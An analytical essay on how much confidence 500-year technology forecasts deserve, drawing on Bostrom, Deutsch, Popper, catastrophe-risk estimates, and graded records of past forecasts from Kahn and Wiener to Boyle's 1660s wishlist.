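Deutsch (2012) says in *Constructor Theory* that a valid argument for impossibility must rest on a law of nature. He thought that disputes over aeroplanes, nuclear power and controlled fusion had been "more about the participants' intuitions than science". But Newcomb did cite a law of nature, so the argument must also show that the law covers every design, including those the critic hasn't thought of. Newcomb compared flight to squaring the circle, but the proof that this can't be done with ruler and compass covers every possible construction, and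 he had no comparable proof for aircraft.

Even a sound judgment about what is possible is only as reliable as the physical law behind it. In the 1920s, physicists found that energy seemed to go missing when certain nuclei decayed. Wolfgang Pauli guessed that an unknown particle was carrying it off, and later observations supported his guess. If the evidence had instead shown that the energy was really lost, physicists would have had to give up the law of conservation of energy and, with it, the case against perpetual motion.

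Newcomb and Rutherford are weak evidence that experts who say "impossible" are usually wrong, though people often quote them to suggest it. Their statements are famous because they were wrong, and nobody collects the thousands of correct refusals to fund a perpetual motion machine. Refuting a claim of impossibility also shows only that the thing is possible, so the other four steps still need an argument.

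### Does everything possible happen eventually?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to supply that argument with his Technological Completion Conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological work does not "effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom reasons that knowledge and instruments improve broadly, so research on something else may provide the capability indirectly or make the direct approach so easy that a tiny effort is enough. On this view, funding decisions affect when people gain a capability, but not whether they do.

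Bostrom says the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop with any amount of effort, or people might never get round to developing it. He doesn't think difficulty alone is a good reason to say "never", because a long series of feasible steps just takes a long time. The exception would be a very complex system that tolerates no errors and that engineers can't build by trial and error or test in parts.

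A starship may come close to that exception. Engineers can test an engine in an afternoon, but a full-length test of a life-support system for a 250-year flight takes 250 years. A crew would have to leave by 2276 to arrive by 2526, so unless that test began now, the first full-length test would be the voyage itself.

The conjecture also supports the prediction of a machine that can do any intellectual work more than the prediction that people will reach another star. It concerns capabilities, and Bostrom adds that having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. Such a machine is itself a capability, but reaching another star would require people to use one, so the conjecture could be true even if no crew ever left.

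Showing that a technology is possible doesn't show when it will arrive. Bostrom asks people who doubt a technology whether they really mean never: "Not even in 50 years? 200 years? 10,000 years?" That's a good question for someone who says "never", but a person can think that 10,000 years would probably be enough and that 500 probably would not.

Bostrom gives a reason why a distant date can be easier to predict than a near one. A traveller's friends may not know where she is an hour after she sets out, but after five hours they can be confident that she has arrived. The claim "within 500 years" is appealing for much the same reason. But the friends can be confident because they know roughly how long the trip takes, and nobody knows how long it takes to develop a starship.

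Deutsch goes further in one respect, arguing that every physical change the laws of nature don't forbid is "achievable, given the right knowledge" (quoted in Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*). He reasons that if some permitted change stayed out of reach whatever people knew, there would have to be a reason, and that reason would itself be a law of nature, so the change would be forbidden after all.

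Even if Deutsch is right, "achievable" only means that the knowledge would be enough if people had it, and he doesn't guarantee that they will get it. *Constructor Theory* also separates performing a task from building the machine that performs it and gathering the materials. Deutsch считает whether a task is possible to be one of the "timeless truths" of physics, so its possibility gives no reason to expect it by 2526 rather than 3526.

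His own view of machine intelligence illustrates this. In 2012 he wrote that artificial general intelligence "must be possible" and that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He thought only one idea might be missing, but did not say when anyone would have it. AI systems have since learned to do a great deal of intellectual work. The universality of computation was as true in 1950 as it is now, so it can't explain why that progress came when it did.

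Popper's argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* counts against putting a date on future knowledge. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that no scientific method can predict what people will come to know, so nobody can predict the course of history. The second premise is crucial and close to a point of logic, because anyone who could spell out next century's discovery today would already have made it.

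Newcomb imagined asking the wisest person alive around 1800 to guess what the nineteenth century would bring. He thought the guess would probably have included airships and flying machines, but not the steamship, the railway, the telegraph or the telephone.

Popper's argument counts against confident pessimists as much as optimists, since a person who says "never" is also making a claim about what people will fail to discover. The argument does not apply to several kinds of forecast. Some predictions need no new discovery, as Dyson thought was true of his slower ship. Popper also accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. And people can reasonably expect a problem to be solved without knowing the solution. For example, a teacher who has watched earlier classes work on hard puzzles can be confident that someone in a class of thirty will solve the next one. A forecaster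 who is 99 percent sure that people will find a way to build a starship needs a similar record of comparable problems.

### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

Many writers assume that once people learn how to build a technology, somebody will build it. Quillette's *The Innovation Trap* (2026) lists "relentless innovation" and "inevitable proliferation" among the patterns that recur across history, though it presents them as conjectures that have survived scrutiny rather than as fixed laws. Such patterns have a selection problem, because a history of how technologies spread leaves out the ones that nobody built.

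The research group AI Impacts has looked for counterexamples. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern about harm to others. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, written for AI Impacts in 2023, Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from three of these cases.

One is geoengineering, which here means releasing particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Korzekwa puts the possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at about a thousandth of that. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Opponents object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, though showing that would require experiments.

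Nuclear power is another example. Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. A third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but the first challenge trial of a covid vaccine took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

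The nuclear case also shows that a decision not to use a technology can make it harder to build. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of a plant by a steady fraction, as happens with most new technologies. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants, so they learned less about building them cheaply and safely. Someone estimating the starship's chances therefore can't treat public attitudes as separate from engineering progress.

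These cases are weaker evidence against a 500-year claim than they may seem. Korzekwa's own main doubt is that it's unclear who would have profited, so perhaps nobody had a strong incentive. The table in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the earliest resistance to 1964, so the record covers only about an eighth of 500 years. All three technologies also exist already or could exist soon if a government changed its mind. If the claim is only that a technology will exist somewhere, it takes just one willing country, and France built many nuclear plants while Italy was closing its own.

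How reassuring that is depends on how many countries or companies could do it alone. Only a few could afford Dyson's starship, and a 1963 treaty prohibits the nuclear explosions in space that would propel it. Many companies and governments would profit from a machine that can do any intellectual work, and Korzekwa expects the gains from AI to be easier to capture than those from nuclear power or geoengineering. So one could reasonably be much more confident that somebody will want such a machine than that somebody will pay for the starship.

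### "If nothing goes wrong"

Bostrom's conjecture applies only if research continues, Chalmers's forecast only if there are no defeaters, and Dyson's only if there is no catastrophe. Conditional forecasts like these are legitimate, but if the condition fails, the forecast is void rather than wrong. An unconditional claim such as "people will reach another star by 2526", by contrast, would be false if civilisation collapsed in 2200.

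The unconditional probability of a technology is roughly its conditional probability multiplied by the probability that the condition holds. This leaves out the chance that the technology arrives even if the condition fails, but a starship is unlikely to arrive after research has stopped for good. Someone who is 99 percent sure of the starship if research continues, and 80 percent sure that research will continue, should forecast the starship with about 79 percent confidence. Chalmers's condition is especially broad because it covers most of what could go wrong with the third and fourth items on the list.

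Estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary widely, but several are high enough to rule out near-certainty. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects, at one in six over the next hundred years. If the same risk held in each of five centuries, which Ord does not claim, the chance of getting through all five would be (5/6)^5, or about 40 percent. The philosopher John Leslie, whom Bostrom cites, put the chance that humanity won't survive the next five centuries at 30 percent, which leaves a 70 percent chance that it will.

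Bostrom notes that such numbers may be biased, since scholars who think the danger is great are more likely to write books about it. But even if everything else were certain, the risk could be no more than about 0.2 percent per century to justify 99 percent confidence in a 500-year prediction. That is about one-eightieth of Ord's figure.

These caps apply in full only to a technology that arrives at the very end of the period, because a catastrophe in 2400 can't undo an arrival in 2300. A constant rate of 0.92 percent a year gives a technology a 99 percent chance of arriving within 500 years. If every century also carries Ord's one-in-six risk of catastrophe, the chance that the technology arrives before any catastrophe falls to about 83 percent, which is still well above the 40 percent cap.

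The risk also weakens the claim about a starship more than the claim about a thinking machine. Any kind of catastrophe could prevent the starship from being built. But more than half of Ord's one in six comes from AI, and most of that share doesn't count against the claim about the machine, because the machine would probably have to exist before it could cause the disaster.

Some disasters that humanity would survive could also make a dated prediction fail. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that would leave people alive but unable ever to rebuild. His conjecture could therefore still hold after a 300-year dark age, but a crew that has to leave by about 2275 could not wait that long.

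### More than one way to succeed

Defenders of long-range claims can reasonably reply that multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps covers only one way of succeeding, and there may be several. *The Principle of Optimism*, a text drawn from Deutsch's writing, describes a prisoner who has promised the king to make a horse talk. He might learn a conjuring trick, escape, or persuade the king to repeal the law he broke, and although each is unlikely, he needs only one to work.

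If there are three independent ways to build a starship and each has a 60 percent chance of working, the chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent. The chance that at least one works is nearly 94 percent. With seven independent ways, each with even odds, it would be over 99 percent. Rutherford made the mistake of judging the prospects of atomic energy by only one method, the proton beam.

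But the routes are seldom independent. A ship driven by bombs, a ship with a fusion engine and a sail pushed by lasers all need a crew that can live in space for generations, so if that is impossible, all three fail. Extra designs also help only with the steps they affect. If they raise the chance of finding a way to build the ship from 95 to 99.9 percent, while the other four steps stay at 95, the probability of the whole claim rises from 77 to 81 percent.

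To justify a much higher probability, the speaker needs alternatives at the other steps as well. For example, several rival governments might each be willing to fund the research, and a settlement beyond Earth might continue it after a disaster on Earth. Each alternative would be a reason for more confidence, but would need its own evidence.

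## How forecasts of ten to fifty years turned out

No large set of 500-year forecasts is old enough to check, so the closest evidence comes from forecasts of ten to fifty years. Several researchers have each checked hundreds of these against what happened, and found success rates from 14 to 76 percent. Some of that spread reflects the forecasters' skill, but much of it comes from what each researcher counted as a success.

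### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they called "very likely" in the last third of the century. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright scored the list in 2002. Eight experts independently rated each innovation from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", short for "What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant the innovation hadn't happened yet. An innovation passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 did.

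*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that Albright found about 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but less than about 50 percent in all other fields. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, while the worst included human hibernation lasting months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

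The pass mark has odd effects. An innovation would fail, with an average of 2.125, if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, but it would pass if four judges called it a bingo and the other four said it hadn't happened. Muehlhauser points out that averaging such ratings is technically improper, but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result.

Kahn and Wiener gave some idea of their confidence in their list of one hundred innovations. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". They then listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, meaning probabilities from about 17 to 83 percent. They must therefore have put each of the original hundred above 83 percent,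 rather than merely thinking most of them fairly likely. Muehlhauser concludes that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true and were hugely overconfident.

A forecaster who gave a 90 percent chance to each of the 100 innovations, 45 of which arrived, would have a Brier score of 0.45. This is worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50 percent to each, which takes no knowledge of technology.

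### "By 2000" and "around 2000"

If a technology forecast for 2000 arrives in 1970, the forecast is right when read as "by 2000" but wrong by 30 years when read as "around 2000". Researchers who grade old forecasts have to choose between these readings, and the choice can change the result a great deal.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) graded about 300 technology forecasts. It counted a forecast as a success if the event happened early or late by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's horizon. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39 percent of its forecasts of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones. The study discarded horizons of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14 percent figure covers only forecasts of between ten and 20 years.

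Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, used the same 30 percent rule in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), an evaluation that Muehlhauser later commissioned. It covers forecasts of ten years or more about technology, population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and judged 761 specific enough to check. The team was able to determine the outcomes of 435, and 152 of those (35 percent) succeeded.

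Under the rule, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeds only if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. After removing 12 extreme misses, Mullins had 423 forecasts. The predicted event had happened at some point for 236 of these (56 percent), but only 36 percent of the 423 were close enough to the predicted date to succeed.

For a 500-year horizon, the rule would allow an error of 150 years either way. A prediction made in 2026 that a crew will reach another star by 2526 would count as correct if the crew arrived between 2376 and 2676. It would count as wrong if they arrived in 2300, even though most people would consider the prediction a great success.

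Mullins's team also graded "within" differently from "by". They read "by the year 2526" as a prediction of that year, with the 30 percent margin around it. They read "within 500 years" as a range from the date of the forecast to the deadline, and accepted any date in it. Most speakers would use the two phrases interchangeably, but for some arrival dates a forecast would be graded correct with one phrase and incorrect with the other.

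| Crew arrives in | "By 2526", ordinary meaning | "By 2526", Mullins's rule | "Within 500 years", Mullins's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2300 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 2450 | Right | Right | Right |
| 2600 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

A forecast that something will happen by a certain date is correct even if it happens much earlier, so such forecasts shouldn't be scored with a rule that penalises early arrival. The success rates that Fye and Mullins found therefore probably understate how often "by this date" forecasts come true. They are better evidence of how badly people estimate when something will happen.

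### Which forecasts did better

Forecasts that extended numerical trends did best in Mullins's data, apart from a group of seven that combined several methods. Of the 80 trend forecasts, 38 (48 percent) succeeded. The success rate was 38 percent for computer models and similar methods, 30 percent for imagined scenarios and 16 percent for expert opinion. Mullins concluded that trend forecasts are more accurate than expert opinion.

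It's hard to know how much of the gap between expert and trend forecasts to blame on the experts, because the forecasts came from few documents and those documents covered different subjects. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from a 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation. Half of the successful trend forecasts came from NASA's *Outlook for Space*. One of the three documents that supplied trend forecasts was a United Nations study of urban and rural population, which changes far more predictably than most technology.

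Studies have reached different results on how well experts predict whether something will happen, which is mostly what claims like "within 500 years" are about. Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. In Mullins's later data, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts came true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts based on numerical trends.

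Mullins also reports that every method was more accurate than guessing, but the figures for experts don't support this. The team modeled a guesser who picks a year at random from the next 36, for an event equally likely to happen in any of the next 59. This guesser would succeed 21 percent of the time, while experts succeeded 17 percent of the time once the team had removed the extreme misses. The statistical test could only show whether a method was *worse* than guessing. The experts' result wasn't bad enough to show that, and Mullins took this to mean that they were better. Trend forecasts did beat the guesser, succeeding nearly 50 percent of the time.

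Ten-year forecasts succeeded nearly three times as often as random guesses would have, while forecasts of more than 20 years did only slightly better than chance. The success rates were similar, at 34 percent for ten years, 33 percent for 11 to 20 years and 36 percent for more than 20 years, and Mullins concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another. But the 30 percent rule makes longer forecasts easier targets, because it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one. By Mullins's figures, a random guess has a 12 percent chance of success at ten years and a 32 percent chance at thirty.

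Seen this way, Mullins's results fit better with the decline that Fye and colleagues found, but the success rates still differ. In Mullins's sample, 37 percent of the technology forecasts succeeded, and all of the technology forecasts looked ten years or more ahead. Fye and colleagues found a success rate of 14 percent for long horizons. The choice of documents probably matters a lot, since the success rate was 68 percent for NASA's *Outlook for Space* and 16 percent for the RAND study.

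### Counting things that partly happened

Forecasts of military technology had the highest success rate. Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 forecasts for 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology would exist by 2020. A technology counted as existing if any country had a fully tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in experimental use. Kott and Perconti called the overall accuracy "quite high", and Karnofsky puts it at 76 percent in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022).

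This was a more generous test than Mullins's. Technologies that arrived early counted, they did not have to be in general use, and the judges could give partial credit, such as half a point for a half-true forecast. Kott and Perconti had also left out publications with few technical details and statements too vague to assess. But they were harsh in removing the forecasters' caveats. If an author had written that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in research, they graded the claim that it *would* be available.

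All 81 forecasts also predicted that something would exist, so a judge inclined to say yes would raise the score. A much smaller study that Kott and Perconti describe avoided this problem. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen and the other nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Random guessing would get at least 13 right about 5 percent of the time.

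Japan has the largest record of this kind. Since 1971 its government has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years, using the Delphi method, in which experts fill in a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then fill it in again. The first five surveys, up to 1992, covered 4,320 topics and looked about 30 years ahead. Later panels of experts judged that around 70 percent of the topics had been realised, fully or in part (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*).

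Most of that figure comes from forecasts that were only partly realised. A chart in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2011) shows that about twenty years after the fifth survey, 10 percent of its topics had been fully realised and another 58 percent partly. The experts were therefore right 68 percent of the time if partial success counts, and 10 percent if it does not. For the first survey, the corresponding figures are 64 and 28 percent.

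The panels also ignored dates, because it was often hard to say exactly when something had been realised. Some dates were badly wrong. In a survey carried out just before February 1997, experts expected researchers to clone livestock from a body cell in 2015. That February, Scottish scientists announced that they had already done so with Dolly the sheep. The forecasts for cancer were too early. Every survey asked when doctors would be able to stop tumours from spreading, and the expected date moved later each time.

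Yokoo's most useful finding for longer horizons is that the share of unrealised topics, about 30 percent, did not shrink as the years passed, even though the share of fully realised topics grew. Yokoo suggests that some of the unrealised topics were impossible within a few decades, and that others had become obsolete or meaningless. In the fourth and fifth surveys, another technology had overtaken about 30 percent of the unrealised topics. The experts had expected ISDN, a digital telephone network, to connect almost every country by 2004. More time would not make that forecast come true, because nobody wants the network any more.

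### Is the futurists' record "fine"?

Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common objection was that such predictions nearly always fail, and he wanted to know whether thoughtful people could say anything useful about the distant future. To test this, the consultancy Arb Research graded predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky picked them because their fame came from their stories and was unlikely to depend on having forecast well.

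Arb searched about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein for predictions and marked each one right, wrong or ambiguous. Among predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, and Heinlein about 35 percent. Karnofsky found Asimov impressive. In 1964, Asimov had predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, and that people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Karnofsky judged the three writers' overall record "fine". Arb's report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), was slightly less favorable, concluding that the predictions "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

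Graders who hold futurists to their exact words get far lower figures. They found that only four of 59 Kurzweil predictions on a list from Wikipedia came true (7 percent), as did about 3 percent of the predictions in the first part of physicist Michio Kaku's 1997 book *Visions*. Kurzweil and Kaku are not among Arb's three, so Asimov may simply have been a better forecaster. But both sides of the dispute have looked at Kurzweil, and they disagree about him too. Karnofsky places his record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

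One source of the disagreement is how the graders' ratings are combined. In 2020, volunteers rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019. Around 12 percent of the individual ratings were "true", but when the ratings for each prediction are averaged, only three of the 105 predictions, or about 3 percent, come out as "true".

The success rate also depends on how near misses are counted. Suppose 40 of someone's 100 predictions are right, 40 are wrong and 20 are near misses. Leaving out the near misses, as Karnofsky did, gives a success rate of 50 percent, while counting them as wrong gives 40 percent. A strict grader would also throw out predictions that something "may well" happen, because they can't be wrong.

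The graders often disagree about what a prediction means. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would be using personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. In 2009, they were using computers the size of books. Because Kurzweil wrote "and", a strict grader marks the whole prediction wrong, while a lenient one might give partial credit for predicting that computers would shrink.

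A prediction Heinlein made in about 1950 is even harder to grade. He wrote that "Interplanetary travel is waiting at your front door", cash on delivery, and "It's yours when you pay for it." Arb took this as a forecast of cheap commercial trips to other planets and marked it wrong. A reader commenting on Karnofsky's article argued that Heinlein meant the technology would be ready as soon as somebody was willing to fund it, and that this was correct. They disagree about whether Heinlein was predicting what people would do or only what they could do if they paid for it, and no fact about space travel can settle that.

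The same reader objected to Arb marking as correct Heinlein's prediction that a giant radar network and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had apparently given credit for autopilots. The person who had collected the data agreed to change the grade to "ambiguous", but the reader thought the prediction was completely wrong.

Karnofsky called Heinlein's overall results "really bad". But in *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions*, the novelist John C. Wright graded 20 of the predictions and found them "on the whole, both bold and accurate".

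Software has not solved the problem yet. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used language models to find and grade the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of the predictions they found matched ones in Arb's data, and the models gave seven of those the same grade as Arb. Spicer had already adjusted the instructions several times to bring the models' generally harsher grades closer to Arb's. Better models may well agree more often, but somebody still has to decide how strict they should be.

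Some of the successful predictions were also very easy. Kurzweil correctly predicted that there would be no global economic collapse by 2019, and Heinlein correctly predicted that nobody would have invented time travel. Arb therefore rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5, though those ratings are matters of opinion too.

Karnofsky's lenient approach is reasonable for deciding whether a writer is worth reading, since a person can get the details wrong and still notice something important. It is less suitable for judging claims of near-certainty. A prediction that a crew will almost certainly reach another star by 2526 is about that exact event, so it should get no partial credit if only a few robotic probes reach Proxima.

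### From 50 years to 500

These success rates can't simply be extended to longer forecasts. Albright's judges found that about 45 percent of Kahn and Wiener's innovations had arrived within 33 years, which implies a hazard rate of about 1.8 percent a year if the rate is constant. Over 500 years, that rate would give every innovation on the list, including human hibernation, a 99.99 percent chance of arriving.

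The calculation is wrong because it treats all the innovations as equally likely to arrive each year. The easy ones tend to come first, so those still missing after 33 years are harder on average than the original hundred. The 30 percent still unrealized in the Japanese surveys suggests that some will never arrive. If that share never did, an innovation picked at random would have at most a 70 percent chance of arriving.

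The existing studies also don't provide a trend that can be extended to 500 years. The longest forecasts in Mullins's study were for 36 years ahead, and Asimov's best-known ones were for 50. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply after ten years, while Mullins found that the success rate barely changed, so there is no agreed trend to extend. The forecasts were also mostly about things that people of the time could imagine having fairly soon, whereas a crewed starship is further from today's engineering than business computers were from the engineering of 1967.

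The evidence of overconfidence is easier to apply to longer forecasts. Kahn and Wiener had staff, money and five years of the Hudson Institute's research, but fewer than half of the innovations they thought very likely arrived on time. A 500-year deadline leaves more time for a prediction to come true, but the person who sets it knows much less about the period. If experts' confidence was a poor guide to the next 33 years, confidence about the next 500 should count for very little without further argument.

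The differences in accuracy between fields may partly carry over to longer-range forecasts. Forecasts about computing and communications did best in Albright's study, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies. In the Japanese surveys, information technology had a high share of fully realised topics, while transport and energy lagged. Clarke, a rocket expert, expected in 1949 that robot explorers would be dotted all over Mars by 1983. These results are modest evidence that forecasts of a machine that can do any intellectual work deserve more confidence than forecasts of a starship. However, Fye and colleagues could not explain the advantage from their data, and most of these forecasts covered a few decades in which computers improved exceptionally fast.

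## What became of predictions made centuries ago

A few writings about future technology are old enough to check against centuries of later developments. The most useful is a list the chemist Robert Boyle wrote in the 1660s of 24 things he hoped science would achieve. The Royal Society (2010) published it in full from the manuscript in its archives. Boyle gave no dates and did not claim that any item would come true. He therefore had no need to leave out goals that looked unlikely, which makes the list better for estimating a base rate.

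### Grading Boyle's wishes

People have had about 360 years to work on the list. The rough sorting below compares each item's wording with what anyone had achieved by 2026.

| Grade | Items | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | Flying; staying long under water and working there; faster growth from seed; transmuting metals; parabolic and hyperbolic lenses; light, hard armour; finding longitude; varnish that gives off perfume when rubbed | 8 |
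| Partly achieved | Longer life; marks of youth, such as new teeth; transmuting species; the "alkahest" and other solvents; drugs for pain, sleep, memory and imagination; a ship that sails in all winds and one that can't sink | 6 |
| Not achieved | Curing wounds at a distance; curing diseases at a distance or by "transplantation"; gigantic size; swimming like a fish by training alone; malleable glass; pendulums at sea and in watches; needing little sleep; a perpetual light | 8 |
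| Too vague | Pleasing dreams and physical exercises; great strength and agility | 2 |

Another grader could reasonably grade several of these differently. The transmutation of metals has been achieved as worded, since nuclear reactors turn uranium into plutonium by the tonne. But Boyle presumably had gold in mind, and making gold in an accelerator costs far more than the gold is worth. Nobody has found the alkahest, a liquid that would dissolve anything, but Boyle also listed "other" solvents, and chemists have many of those.

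Whether the first item, "The Prolongation of Life", has come true depends on whose life Boyle meant. *A wishlist of scientific breakthroughs by Robert Boyle*, a blog post, counts it as a success because life expectancy was about 35 years in 17th-century England, while the world average in 2014 was 71.5. The post mentions that the old figure was low mainly because so many infants and children died. Much of the gain therefore comes from more people reaching old age, whereas Boyle may have wanted old people to live longer.

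Navigators needed an accurate clock to find their longitude, and Boyle hoped that a pendulum could keep time at sea. A rolling ship disturbs a pendulum, so the clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem in the 18th century with a spring-driven timekeeper instead. A strict grader would mark Boyle's item as failed, although people reached its goal by another method. The Japanese panels similarly found that other technologies had overtaken some of their topics.

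Some items on Boyle's list look like successes only because words have changed meaning. One is the cure of diseases by transplantation. Physicians of Boyle's time used "transplantation" for passing a disease from the patient into an animal or a plant, which is probably what he meant. In the Royal Society's *Robert Boyle's astonishing scientific wishlist*, Jonathan Ashmore, spokesperson for an exhibition that included the list, counts this item as a normal part of medicine today. Curing wounds at a distance, which a generous reader today could count as remote surgery, probably referred to a popular treatment in which the healer put ointment on the weapon instead of the wound.

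Nearly everything on the list counts as fulfilled if any modern counterpart is accepted. Growth hormone makes some children taller, folding phones contain glass that bends, stimulants postpone sleep and electric lamps burn all night. The only exception is swimming like a fish through training alone. This is roughly the view in the blog post, according to which people have worked out "almost everything" on the list "in some fashion".

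| What counts as a success | Successes | Share after 360 years | Share after 500 years at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full achievements only | 8 of 24 | 33% | 43% |
| Partial achievements too, leaving out vague items | 14 of 22 | 64% | 75% |
| Any modern counterpart | 23 of 24 | 96% | 99% |

The same 24 wishes can therefore support a 500-year estimate of either near-certainty or slightly less than even odds. The last column is probably too favorable to Boyle under all three rules, because it assumes the remaining items are no harder than those already achieved.

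### Bacon's machines and Wilkins's Moon

The friar Roger Bacon wrote about future machines four centuries before Boyle. In a letter from about 1260 (excerpted in Lapham's Quarterly as *In the Cloud*), he listed ships that one man could steer and that would outrun ships rowed by a crew, cars that moved without any animal, a flying machine with wings that beat when its passenger turned a crank, and devices for walking on the seabed. In 1638, John Wilkins, a 24-year-old Oxford graduate, published a book about the Moon. One of its propositions was that posterity might "find out a conveyance to this other world" (quoted in Edward Worth Library, 2014).

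| Idea | Described | An early success | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on the seabed | about 1260 | Edmond Halley's diving bell, 1691 | about 430 |
| A car without animals | about 1260 | Nicolas Cugnot's steam wagon, 1769 | about 510 |
| A fast ship without oarsmen | about 1260 | Robert Fulton's steamboat, 1807 | about 550 |
| A flying machine | about 1260 | The Wright brothers' aeroplane, 1903 | about 640 |
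| Travel to the Moon | 1638 | Apollo 11, 1969 | 331 |

If Bacon had added "within 500 years" to his predictions, he would have been wrong about the car, the ship and the flying machine. Cugnot's wagon missed that deadline by only about a decade, but it moved at walking pace, and Bacon had promised "inestimable speed". The Wrights' aircraft doesn't match his description of a flying machine either, because it had fixed wings and a petrol engine rather than wings flapped by a crank. In 2010, 750 years after Bacon, a Canadian team briefly flew an aircraft with flapping wings, but the pilot moved them with his legs, without a crank.

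Bacon was probably not making predictions. He wrote "it is possible" of each machine, which claims only that it could be built, and then said that people had already made all of them except the flying machine. He had not seen a flying machine, but knew "a wise man who has thought out the artifice". If he believed this, he was describing the technology of his own day, mostly incorrectly.

Wilkins was more clearly looking ahead. According to The Conversation's *Flying Chariots and Exotic Birds*, he added his designs for a flying chariot to the second edition, in 1640, after reading a story in which geese tow a man to the Moon. Some of his designs were powered by human muscle and others by large birds. He worried about carrying enough food and surviving the cold, thin air.

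None of these designs could have worked. Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar travel, explains that Wilkins thought a traveller would escape gravity at a height of about 20 miles and could then sail on easily. He was right that people could reach the Moon, but his reason was false. He also hoped to trade with the Moon's inhabitants and expected colonies there as soon as people learned to fly. The Moon has no inhabitants, and there is still no colony, although people learned to fly in 1903. According to Rickwood's *Journeying to the Moon*, twelve people have walked on the Moon. All of them came home within days.

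### Why these cases are a poor sample

Successful predictions are more likely to be repeated than failed ones, which can badly distort estimates of how often predictions come true. Suppose people made 1,000 predictions in the 17th century and 100 came true. If later writers retell half of the successes but only one in fifty of the failures, a reader today will come across 50 successes and 18 failures. The predictions will seem to have been right about 74 percent of the time instead of 10 percent.

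Popular accounts of Bacon usually mention the cars in his letter but leave out the model of the heavens he describes some paragraphs later. He suggests that a skilled experimenter might build one that would turn by itself once a day, in step with the sky, and he thought a king's treasure would hardly compare with it. Such a model would be close to a perpetual motion machine, and nobody has built one.

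Boyle's list survived as part of a large archive, so its survival didn't depend on anyone finding it impressive. According to Birkbeck's *The Boyle Archive*, his letters, drafts and notes on everything from medicine to theology went to the Royal Society together in 1769. The list became famous only when someone found it impressive enough to exhibit, which the society did for its 350th anniversary. Items are selected again when the list is retold. Nautilus' *Has Science Realized This 350-Year-Old Alchemist Wish List?* (2015) presents eight of the 24 items and calls them "predictions".

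A fairer sample would select documents without regard to their contents. A researcher could draw pages at random from the archives of Boyle and his contemporaries and list every device or power that anyone hoped for. Before looking up any outcomes, the researcher would decide what each phrase meant at the time and what would count as success. Unfulfilled wishes would stay in the sample, with a note of how long ago each was written down. Even then, the sample would cover only people whose papers somebody thought worth keeping.

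### Better at "whether" than "when"

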